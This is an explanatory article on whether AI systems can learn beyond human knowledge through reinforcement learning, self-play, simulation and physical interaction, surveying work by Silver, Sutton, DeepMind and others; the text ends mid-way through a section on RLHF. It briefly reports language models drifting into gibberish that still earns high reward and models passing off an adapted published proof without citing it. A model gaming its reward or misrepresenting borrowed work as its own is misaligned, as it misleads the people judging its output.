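# Can AI learn beyond human knowledge from its own experience? Staged routes from human feedback to self-play, virtual worlds and the physical world

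## What do "experience" and "beyond human knowledge" mean?

Most current AI systems learn first from material that people have made. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, starts by learning to predict the next word in vast amounts of human writing, and its developers then adjust it with examples and ratings from people. Some researchers think this approach has an inherent limit, because a system that imitates people has no obvious way to surpass them. They propose letting systems act and learn from what happens. For example, a program can play millions of games against itself, submit proofs to a proof checker, practise in a simulated world or move a robot arm in a real room.

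In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) gave the best-known recent statement of the view that AI can learn beyond human knowledge from its own experience. They expect data from agents' own interactions to "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data", and they argue that new theorems and technologies are not contained in anything people have already written. How far the evidence supports them depends a good deal on what "experience" and "beyond" mean, and people use both words loosely.

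### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a system can learn from the results of its own actions. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it as a loop between an agent, which takes actions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step the agent receives an observation of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later it receives a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The agent picks actions using a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means changing it so that the agent receives more reward.

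Suppose an agent in a small maze stands at a junction between two corridors. The left one reaches the exit in three steps and the right one in five, but the agent cannot see that. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the chapter where Sutton and Barto set out the formal theory, mentions that mazes commonly use a reward of −1 for every step before escape. This reward does not indicate which corridor to take; it only gives longer walks a lower total.

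What the agent tries to maximise is the reward over the whole walk, which the theory calls the return:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. With γ = 0.9, the left corridor gives a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, and the right corridor gives about −4.10. In tasks that never end, a γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite.

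The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy:

v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

The junction has a value of about −3.40, halfway between the two returns, for an agent that picks a corridor by a coin toss. If the agent always goes left, the value rises to −2.71. Value can also differ from immediate reward. In one of the textbook's examples, a square on a grid gives 10 points at once but has a value of only 8.8 for an agent that moves at random, because the square sends the agent to a spot near the edge, where it tends to bump into the wall and lose points.

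The agent can learn the route without being shown it, by averaging the returns that followed each action at the junction. In this maze one walk down each corridor is enough, but when chance affects the returns, the agent needs many walks. Once the average for "left" is higher than the average for "right", the agent shifts its policy towards the left. It can also learn before a walk is over, because the value of each square depends on the value of the next. The first square of the left corridor has a value of −1.9, so the value at the junction is −1 + 0.9 × (−1.9) = −2.71.

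People choose the reward, though, and they can choose badly. In one of the textbook's exercises, a designer gives a robot a reward of +1 for escaping a maze and zero otherwise, with no discounting. Every escape then gets the same total reward, whether it takes three steps or three hundred, so the robot has no reason to hurry. Sutton and Barto also treat the reward computation as part of the environment, even when it physically happens inside the robot, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

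### Human data, synthetic data and experience

Human data means text, demonstrations and judgements that people produced. Much of what is called reinforcement learning still relies on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, the reward comes from a model of people's preferences. Synthetic data means training data that a model generated. Experience means the agent's own actions and the environment's responses to them.

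These categories overlap. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and then, according to Silver and Sutton, generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. The generated proofs are synthetic data because a model wrote them, but they are also experience because the proving system, which is outside the model, responded to its attempts. Silver and Sutton object to fixed methods of generating synthetic data, because a stronger agent will soon outgrow them. Experience keeps changing because an agent meets new situations as it improves.

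Unchecked text from a model contains no responses from an environment. Suppose a language model writes a story about walking through the maze, in which it turns left and finds a door after two steps. The model made up both the actions and the maze's responses, so no real wall could have stopped it. If the model is wrong about the maze, the story will contain the same error, and further training on the story will reinforce it.

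In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices, which a computer can always calculate correctly. Allowing an error of 1%, the network's single best guess was right 20.2% of the time. When it kept 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was right in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it rated most probable was right in only 19.2%, so the network often failed to pick out the right answers it had produced. New models trained on unselected output performed worse than the model that generated it, and more data did not help.

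The missing piece is a verifier, a procedure outside the policy that accepts or rejects an attempt. Examples include proof checkers and test suites for computer programs. A verifier need not be perfect. Feng and colleagues worked out how good it has to be in an idealised case with two possible labels and unlimited data. Let p be the share of wrong labels, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a right one and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Training succeeds if p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ), which means that right labels outnumber wrong ones among those the verifier keeps. With no filter, p must be below one half. A verifier that keeps 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones raises this limit to three quarters. A more powerful model is not necessarily a better verifier. In news summarisation, having the newer Llama-3 select among Llama-2's summaries gave worse results than having Llama-2 select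 them itself.

A verifier has limits, however, and the model inherits them. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied models that train repeatedly on their own output, filtered by a verifier that gives only a yes or no for each sample. An image model that started from 500 handwritten digits produced, after 40 filtered rounds, digits that looked about as good as those of a model trained on the full set of 60,000. Without the filter, quality collapsed. But their proof, for the simple case of fitting a linear equation, shows that in the long run the model settles on whatever the verifier accepts as true. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. A human rater with a blind spot will pass it on to the model. A proof checker has very little bias on the one question it settles, which is probably a large part of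 why mathematics is so prominent in this debate.

One theoretical objection to the idea of adding information comes from the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. It states that if Y is computed from data X, Y cannot carry more information than X about whatever X describes. By that reasoning, AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess from the rules alone by playing itself, should have learned almost nothing, because the rules and the learning algorithm fit into a short program. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the theorem assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. When an observer's computing power is limited, working out the consequences of the rules produces structure that it could not otherwise have had. They tested this idea by training language models to predict the state of cellular automata, rows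 of black and white cells that change by a fixed rule, after 48 steps. One rule produced patterns so simple that there was hardly anything to learn. Another produced output that looked random to the models, and they made no progress. With a third, the models kept improving as they trained. The three programs are nearly identical and take the same amount of computation to run, so computation can create something to learn but is not guaranteed to.

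So an environment can add two different things. One is facts that an agent can't work out by thinking, such as how slippery a particular floor is to a robot. The other is consequences of what the agent already knows but hasn't worked out. In information-theoretic terms, someone with a complete map of a maze already has the route, but they still have to find it. A proof checker provides the second kind, because its verdict follows from the axioms and the proof, but the model could not reliably have predicted it.

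Learning from experience can include learning from people. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", and give the example of a dog, which learns entirely from experience, much of which involves humans. They distinguish judging an action in advance from reporting its results. An expert who reads a cake recipe and says it is good is giving a prior opinion. Someone who eats the cake and says it was tasty is part of the environment, and Silver and Sutton count that report as a grounded reward, one that measures the consequences of an action.

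### Three claims that "beyond" can make

An ability is new to the model if the system can do something after training that it could not do before. The maze agent's route is new in this sense, even though the maze's builder already knew it. Showing that an ability is new requires comparing the trained system with the earlier one, and giving the earlier one many attempts. Suppose that training on checked answers had raised the accuracy of the eigenvalue network's first guess from 20% to 50%. This might not be a new ability, because the original network already had a right answer among its 50 candidates in 60% of cases, and training might only have moved that answer to the top. Researchers therefore use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the original system still fails after thousands of attempts at problems that the trained system solves, the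 case for a new ability is fairly strong. Arguments about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks a language model's answers, depend largely on this test.

Whether a system is better than people is a separate question from whether it has improved on its own past performance. Games supply the clearest cases. Silver and Sutton list backgammon, Go, chess, poker, StarCraft II and several others in which reinforcement learning "equalled or exceeded human performance". That phrase includes systems that only matched people, and "human" could mean an average player or a champion. Showing that a system is better than the best people requires matches against them, on terms fixed beforehand and in enough games to rule out luck. Even then, people may not have learned anything from the system, just as mathematicians don't get new theorems from pocket calculators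 that are better than any person at long division.

A result is new to humanity if nobody had it before. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), the model constructed arrangements with more such pairs than Erdős's proposed upper limit, using tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. Nine mathematicians published a verification the same day. This is about as strong as evidence of a new result gets, but it does not by itself show that the result came from experience. The tools came from human mathematics, and the model could have encountered them in its training text.

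To go beyond human knowledge, an AI's result must be both correct and new, and correctness is easier to establish. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) points out that software for checking formal proofs can show that a proof is valid but not that it is new. It cites a trial on unpublished research problems in which language models, in several cases, solved a problem by adapting a published proof line by line, including its notation, without citing it.

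A solution to a problem listed as open may not be new either, because the list can miss published solutions. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe how the model found published solutions to ten Erdős problems that the standard online list had not marked as solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, describes a screening of 700 conjectures labelled open on that list. Of the 13 answers it yielded, eight were already in the literature. Establishing novelty therefore requires a search by people who know the field, and even that cannot prove that no earlier solution exists. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), which presents an AI system's proof, reports that a volunteer with a good record of finding earlier solutions found none, but acknowledges that one might exist.

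The number of attempts behind each success also matters. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) criticizes companies for announcing the problems their systems solve but not the ones they fail to solve, which gives outsiders "a numerator without a denominator". A single success is enough to show that a result is new, but judging how reliably a system produces new results requires counting the failures too. The benchmark therefore uses a fixed set of 68 Erdős problems, all open as of August 2026, and accepts only formal proofs.

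## Which staged routes to general intelligence have been proposed?

A program can check a mathematical proof, but most tasks, such as tidying a kitchen or teaching a child Spanish, have no equivalent check. Researchers who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a typical person at most intellectual tasks, have therefore proposed giving agents several kinds of practice. They disagree about the order, especially about whether an agent should begin by learning from people.

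### From human feedback to the physical world

The proposals fit together as a sequence of four steps. This sequence combines ideas from different authors, so it is not an agreed plan.

| Step | Who sets the tasks | What gives the reward | What a trial costs | What limits the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People | People's ratings, or a model that predicts them | A person's time | Raters can be biased, inconsistent or wrong |
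| Self-play | People choose the game; a copy of the agent supplies the opponent | The rules of the game | Computing time | It needs exact rules and a clear result |
| Virtual environments | Designers, or a program that generates tasks | Usually a program that reads the state of the simulated world | Computing time, once engineers have built the world | The simulation differs from reality |
| Physical interaction | The agent's users or developers | Sensors, test results or people's reports of what happened | Real time, plus wear on equipment | Nobody can speed up physical events at will |

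*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an experiment in a virtual world called the Playhouse, where one person set tasks, such as moving objects or answering questions, and another carried them out. The researchers first trained an agent to imitate these players. People then set tasks for the agent, and raters judged videos of some of its attempts. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train the agent to score well on that model. This agent did better than one trained by imitation alone and reached 92% of the success rate of people in the same role. It learned from human feedback in a virtual world without any self-play, so a system can combine or skip stages.

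Human raters are slow and expensive. *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that they disagree with one another and can pass their prejudices on to the model. Developers can have a second AI model compare the answers instead, which is much cheaper. But that model still gives an opinion formed before the results of an answer are seen, so its verdict isn't a grounded reward.

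Self-play does not need human raters. Two copies of a program play each other and the rules determine the winner, so the opponent gets stronger as the player does. However, someone has to write the rules first. Virtual environments allow a wider range of tasks. *Defining a New NLP Playground* (2023) counts anything that responds to actions as an environment, from a programming-language interpreter to the physical world, and suggests that artificial ones "could prepare models for deployment in the physical world". This is the usual reason for putting virtual practice before physical practice, but the paper does not show that it works.

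Physical interaction comes last because it is slow. Silver and Sutton give the example of a new drug, which needs real trials however quickly an AI system designs it. They think this delay may make AI safer by slowing how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

Yonatan Bisk and colleagues described an earlier sequence in *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), with five "world scopes" for language learning: small text collections, the internet, sight and sound, bodily action, and social life. In the last stage, people are partners the system must get along with, whereas the four-step version starts with people as raters whom the system eventually no longer needs.

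### Three eras and four changes

Silver and Sutton's essay also describes stages, but in the history of the field rather than in the training of one agent. In the "era of simulation", reinforcement learning agents mastered games and other closed problems, where a simulator supplied the experience and the reward was exact. They never progressed to open-ended problems, where the reward is hard to define. The "era of human data" brought language models that could attempt almost any task, because people had written about almost everything. Silver and Sutton think that in exchange the field gave up agents' ability to discover knowledge for themselves. They expect the "era of experience" to combine that ability with the breadth of language models.

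The eras don't follow the order of the ladder, since simulation comes before human data. The chart of the eras is a sketch whose vertical axis "suggests" how much of the field's effort goes into reinforcement learning, so it illustrates the account but is not evidence for it.

Silver and Sutton call for four changes. First, they want agents to have a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas a chatbot usually handles a short exchange and carries little or nothing over to the next. A health assistant connected to a user's watch could then see whether last month's advice had improved the user's sleep, and could recommend something that is unpleasant now but helps later. Learning over such long periods is technically demanding. If an agent takes one step a day and discounts later rewards with γ = 0.9, a benefit 100 days away counts for 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003% of its full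 value, so the agent will practically ignore it. With γ = 0.999 the benefit keeps about 90% of its value, but the agent then has to estimate returns from a stream that is far from finished.

Agents' actions and observations would also extend beyond exchanging text with a user. Agents would run code, operate computers through the same screens that people use, and control equipment such as telescopes or laboratory robots. Silver and Sutton note that language models first learned to use software tools largely from human examples, and that developers have increasingly let them run code and observe the results.

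Silver and Sutton also want rewards to be grounded in measurements, with users helping to choose which ones matter. For example, an AI tutor's reward could depend on exam results, and an AI materials scientist's reward could depend on the strength of a sample.

The last change is to planning. Developers have mostly taught language models to reason by training them to imitate human reasoning or match answers people have approved. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought, and they want agents to find better methods through trial and error. They also want agents to learn a world model, which predicts the results of an action. Before recommending a gym, the health assistant would predict the effect on the user's heart rate. It would later compare the prediction with the measurement and correct the model.

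All of this still allows an agent to start with human data. AlphaProof, one of the essay's main examples, began with human proofs. The essay says that human data alone is not enough, but leaves open whether it is a good place to begin.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have since started separate companies, and their plans differ on exactly this point.

Silver left Google DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by two of its investors, Huang and Lin, is the fullest description of its method. They describe a "superlearner" that would discover everything from basic movement to scientific breakthroughs through its own experience, with "No pre-training. No imitation." It would learn "in a world built to teach it", which suggests a simulation, although they don't say what the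 world would contain or who would build it. Their main evidence is Go. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from human games, while its successor AlphaGo Zero used only self-play. They put the gain from dropping human games at over 1,300 Elo points, from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. Even a 400-point lead gives a player an expected score of about 91%. But Go has short, exact rules, and a world in which an agent could rediscover language or physics would need much more than that.

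By September 2026, Ineffable had announced its funding, senior hires and aims. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round in April at a valuation of $5 billion, formed a computing partnership with Google Cloud in July, and added six senior staff, four of them Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, has also invested. Neither these announcements nor Huang and Lin's essay describes an experiment by the company, so the case for its method still depends on what Silver's teams did at DeepMind.

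Sutton founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, his former student. They want agents that never stop learning. A language model can use what a user tells it during a conversation, but its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed. In an interview for Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed say fixed weights cannot work in the long run because the world is far more complex than any agent. They argue that an agent can only roughly approximate the world, so it has to keep adjusting its approximation to whatever part of the world it is in. They call this the "big world hypothesis".

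The same hypothesis is behind Sutton's objection to synthetic data, which he calls "just a big mistake". He argues that a program that generates training data describes a small world and leaves out things such as the wear in a robot's motors or what another person is thinking. Javed adds that someone has to judge which synthetic data is good. To train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, a company would first need experts who understood the problem well enough to produce the right examples, unless the drone learned from its own flights.

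Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, replied that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and that this works well. Javed asked in response how many engineers it took to build the simulator and to correct it each time it failed to match the road. He wants the agent to learn its own simulator from experience so that it can fix the errors itself, and he doesn't object to simulation in general. He and Sutton don't mention Ineffable here, but the same question applies to any world that people build to teach an agent.

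The objection is strongest when people have to design each new dataset by hand, and weaker when a program generates the tasks and a verifier checks the attempts, because the program can produce a very large number of tasks with no further human work. But the agent still learns only about the kind of world the program's designers thought of.

Oak Lab's technical plan starts with the problem of forgetting. If developers update a whole network after every new example, the changes damage what it has already learned. Sutton proposes giving each weight its own step size, which controls how far that weight moves in an update. Most step sizes would be tiny, which would preserve old knowledge, and the system would learn the right sizes as it ran. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, so that the network always has new units to learn with. Javed says developers could not apply these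 methods to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from scratch.

The larger design, which Sutton outlined in the NeurIPS talk *The Oak Architecture*, has the agent build its own abstractions in five steps. An agent exploring a building, for example, might learn to detect doors, set itself the task of reaching one, learn a routine for doing so, learn a model of where the routine usually leaves the agent, and then plan in terms of doors instead of single footsteps. Sutton's claim in the interview that no system has learned a model and then planned with it is too strong, because his own essay with Silver cites a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and Atari games that way. Javed's narrower claim, that no system has done this with abstractions it discovered itself, is easier to defend.

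Oak Lab's plans rest on more published work than Ineffable's announcements do, but that work predates the company. It includes a paper on the big world hypothesis, a twelve-step research programme from 2022 called the Alberta Plan, and an algorithm in *Nature* for adding the random units. The company itself has announced goals, the most ambitious of which, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about as much power as a few light bulbs use. Javed concedes that this is impossible with today's memory chips, but thinks it could be possible in five to ten years with the right algorithms. Sutton supports this estimate by assuming that computers double in efficiency every 18 months. At that rate, efficiency improves a hundredfold in ten years but only tenfold in five, so reaching 20 watts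 in five years would require an agent that could already run on about 200 watts today.

Sutton's view of the starting point also seems to have changed. In 2025 he and Silver wrote that existing technology was a powerful enough foundation if researchers chose the right algorithms. In the post announcing Oak Lab, he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed "fundamentally new ideas".

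### Google DeepMind's pathways beyond human level

The Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) starts from human-level AI, where the staged routes would end, and examines how it might develop into artificial superintelligence. By the paper's standard, a superintelligent system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so across virtually all fields.

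Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways, which can run in parallel: scaling up computing power and data, finding a fundamentally different kind of algorithm, having large numbers of human-level agents work together as an organisation, and having AI systems improve the systems that come after them. For scaling, they multiply three yearly growth rates: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending, and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. This gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth in effective computing power each year. They caution that this growth does not translate directly into intelligence.

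Learning from experience is part of several proposed pathways. According to one estimate, high-quality human text will run out later this decade, and practice in simulations and the real world is one possible replacement. Learning from experience also offers a way for systems to improve their successors. In the method AlphaZero used to learn chess, a model spends extra computing time searching for a better answer than its first guess, and developers train the next model to give the better answer straight away.

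The physical step may be an obstacle. If new scientific concepts can come only from contact with the world, and not from text that people have already organised into concepts, an AI system would have to test its ideas at the speed of chemical reactions and living organisms. Genewein and colleagues treat this as an open question. They suggest that even if this is true, large groups of agents might get well past human level, although no single agent did.

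### Is human data a necessary first step or a detour?

The most direct test of the detour view comes from Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*. They trained several programs to play Go on a small 9×9 board. One learned by reinforcement learning alone, starting from random play and without seeing any human games. Another learned to imitate games by the top 100 players and lost every game to the first.

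Losing to a pure imitator's rival was to be expected, so the more interesting comparison is with programs that imitated people first and then went on to reinforcement learning, as most language models do. Han and colleagues trained these with a penalty that developers commonly use for language models. It lowers the reward when the policy π moves away from the imitation policy π₀:

adjusted reward = r − β Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)]

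The sum runs over the possible actions a, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two possible moves, and the human players chose the better one only 1% of the time. For a program that plays it 99% of the time, the sum is about 4.5. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, switching moves can gain at most 2 points, by turning a certain loss into a certain win. With β = 0.5 the penalty is about 2.25, which is more than the switch can ever gain. With β = 0.1 the penalty is only about 0.45.

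In line with this, the program trained without human data won 92% of its games against the version with β = 0.5, and 66% against the version with β = 0.1. Han and colleagues accept that with no penalty and unlimited training, both routes could lead to the same play. So the experiment mostly measures the harm from staying close to human play, rather than from starting with it. But they argue that developers of language models can't simply remove the penalty, because the models then tend to drift into gibberish that still earns a high reward.

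Their second piece of evidence is less convincing. They gave six language models simple tasks in two deliberately awkward programming languages, and the models averaged 12% in one and 29% in the other. Han and colleagues take this to mean that models trained to predict text don't transfer their reasoning well. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and OpenAI's o1, which had extensive reinforcement learning after ordinary pretraining, was by far the best in the harder language. The result therefore also suggests that a model can start from human text and improve a good deal afterwards.

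The strongest argument for starting with human data is that nobody knows how to learn language by trial and error alone, and Han and colleagues largely agree. A language model chooses each word or part of a word from about 40,000 options. That makes 64 trillion possible sequences of three, so a model with random weights would almost never stumble on a particular short answer and would have nothing to learn from. In Go, by contrast, the first move on a 9×9 board has only 81 options, and a game between two random players still produces a winner, which gives a model something to learn from. Han and colleagues therefore propose to start with artificial tasks that use a very small vocabulary, and to move to natural language, including human text, once the model has learned to reason. Facts would go into a separate memory.

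Genewein and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for the usual order, based on AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. AIXI predicts what will happen in any environment a computer could simulate, gives more weight to simpler explanations, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Recent theory suggests that most of AIXI's ability could come from its predictor. A language model trained on the whole internet might then be a crude version of that predictor, to which developers can add planning. Genewein and colleagues call such arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and do not rule out fundamental flaws in the current approach.

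Alfred Lin, who co-wrote the essay in praise of Ineffable's plan, also made an argument from speed himself when he and Huang interviewed Sutton and Javed. He said that a child at school picks up 10,000 years of accumulated knowledge much faster than anyone could through experience. Javed agreed, and said that an agent's experience should include contact with human culture. Earlier in the interview, when Huang brought up school, Sutton had called it a tiny part of learning and said that no teacher tells a pupil which muscles to move. Javed added that if he moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", a different sound would come out. This is a good argument about bodily skills, where the right action depends on the body, but it is much weaker for history or algebra.

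Sutton and Javed accept the use of human knowledge. Javed says that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, provided that the model keeps learning afterwards. That puts them closer to the usual practice than to Ineffable's plan, despite Sutton's reputation as an opponent of language models. Javed also expects the question of whether to pretrain to matter less over time. Once one robot has learned a great deal, its owners can copy it and let the copy continue learning from there, instead of training each new robot on the internet again.

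## Does learning from human text and human judgement cap a system at human level?

Most developers start with human data, which raises two worries that are easy to confuse. One is that useful human text is running out. The other is that human text contains only what people already know, so a system that learns from it can't surpass them. Silver and Sutton raise both in one paragraph. But an endless supply of text wouldn't address the second worry, and a shortage could stop a model from improving at any level, including one well above most people.

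### How much human text is left?

The most quoted estimate of how much public human text is fit for training comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) put the total at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token is a word or part of a word, so 300 trillion tokens is about 240 trillion English words. The researchers were 80% confident that developers would be using all of this text at some point between 2026 and 2032.

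Two assumptions behind the estimate had changed a lot in two years. In 2022 the same team counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality and predicted that developers would be using all of them by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than curated books and papers, which raised the estimated stock about fivefold. They also found that a model can train on the same text several times without much harm, which raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five.

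There doesn't seem to be a newer count. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, gives the same range for the stock, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, still cites the dates from 2026 to 2032.

According to Epoch AI, the training sets of leading language models have grown 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a stock of text ten times larger would delay the date by only about 2.3 years. How developers use the text matters as much as the size of the stock. Many train a smaller model on more text than is most efficient, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the text will run out by 2027 if developers use five times the efficient amount. Outsiders can't easily check how close the leading companies are to running out, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training sets for several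 of their largest models.

Running out of text would not stop training. Images, video and audio might increase the supply of data tenfold or more, although nobody knows how much they would improve a model's reasoning. Synthetic data is another possible source, but how well it works depends on the stage of training. For pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real data. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster, but the final model is no better than one trained on real data. Synthetic data has worked better in later stages. To train its R1 model to reason, the Chinese company DeepSeek used checkable human-made material that Epoch AI estimates at tens of millions of tokens. From this material the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts, very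 roughly 100,000 for each human token.

So a shortage of text would make the current training method more expensive and push developers towards other data, but it is no particular reason to expect systems to stop at human level.

### Can an imitator beat the people it imitates?

The worry about content looks at first like simple logic, because a perfect copy of a person can do only what the person does. But a language model copies a crowd, and a crowd can be right more often than anyone in it. Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A model that gives each answer as often as the three people gave it will also be right 60% of the time. A model that always gives the majority answer is right whenever at least two of them are:

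0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 people and about 98% of the time in a group of 101, although the individuals are no more accurate.

This assumes the mistakes are independent. If the three people learned from the same faulty textbook and always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as each person alone. Voting can also lower accuracy, even with independent mistakes. If each person is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

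A language model can take something like a majority vote without being instructed to. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a setting called the temperature controls how closely its choices follow those probabilities. Suppose two thirds of players in a chess position moved the rook and one third moved the queen. At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned these proportions picks the rook two thirds of the time. Lower temperatures exaggerate the difference, and at 0.1 the odds in favour of the rook rise from 2:1 to 2¹⁰:1, or 1,024:1.

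Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether this is enough to beat the people in the data. They first proved that, if every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't beat the best expert, because its average score is the average of theirs. They then trained three small language models on human games from a collection of about a billion on Lichess, a free chess site. The first model's games came only from players rated up to 1000, the second's from players up to 1300 and the third's from players up to 1500. The training data gave each game as a string of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

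At a temperature close to zero, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared, as the proof predicts. Most of the gain came from a few positions. For the model with the lowest cap, lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of its chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. That makes sense if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders. Different players make different blunders, so the blunders are outvoted.

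The model with the 1500 cap did not exceed it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players play more alike, which leaves fewer independent mistakes to cancel. Consistent with this, players' moves in common positions became less varied as the cap rose, but this measurement leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position occurs only once. None of the three models got much past 1500, so another possible explanation is that a small network playing without a board can't do better than that. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A rating of 1500 is the level of a decent amateur, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

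Voting is not the only way to pool what people know. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor is the reverse, so each is right 70% of the time overall. If the lawyer wrote 80% of the legal text and the doctor 80% of the medical text, a plain imitator is right on 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of questions in both fields. This works even at temperature 1, because the two are no longer equally likely to have answered each question. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection, and they prove a condition for it in the case of two experts a and b:

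E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

Here r is how well an expert does on a question, and g is the share of the text about that question that the expert wrote. For the imitator to do better than the experts, people have to write more about what they know than about what they don't. If the lawyer and the doctor each wrote half of the text on every question, the sum would be zero and the imitator would be right 70% of the time, as they are.

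Abreu and colleagues tested the idea with simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about a made-up world, so the model could not have learned the facts elsewhere. In one test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on 100 of them got over 80% right, because the wrong answers were scattered and the right one was the most common. In another test, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about those, and with enough experts the model scored close to perfect.

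The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer, because one expert knew the first half and another knew the second. An everyday equivalent is asking where a book's author was born, when one person knows who wrote it and another knows the author's birthplace. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a guess based on simple statistics of the text. It answered more than 60% correctly when it could write down the intermediate step.

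Combining facts in this way can occasionally produce something new to humanity. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to thick blood, while a separate group reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. He was the first to connect these published findings and propose fish oil as a treatment. The idea still needed testing, and a later clinical trial gave it some support.

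So the claim about imitation is partly right. A model that imitates many people can do better than any of them, up to about what they could do if they pooled their knowledge perfectly. But it has no way to discover something that none of them knew and that doesn't follow from what they wrote. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery".

### How people's judgements become a reward

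After training a language model to imitate human text, developers usually have people judge its answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those judgements into a reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed much of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using simulated robots and Atari games, and others later adapted it to text.

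First, the model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Most people find this easier than scoring each answer out of ten, and different people's scores are hard to compare.

The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would choose. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to rank things from pairwise contests:

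P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

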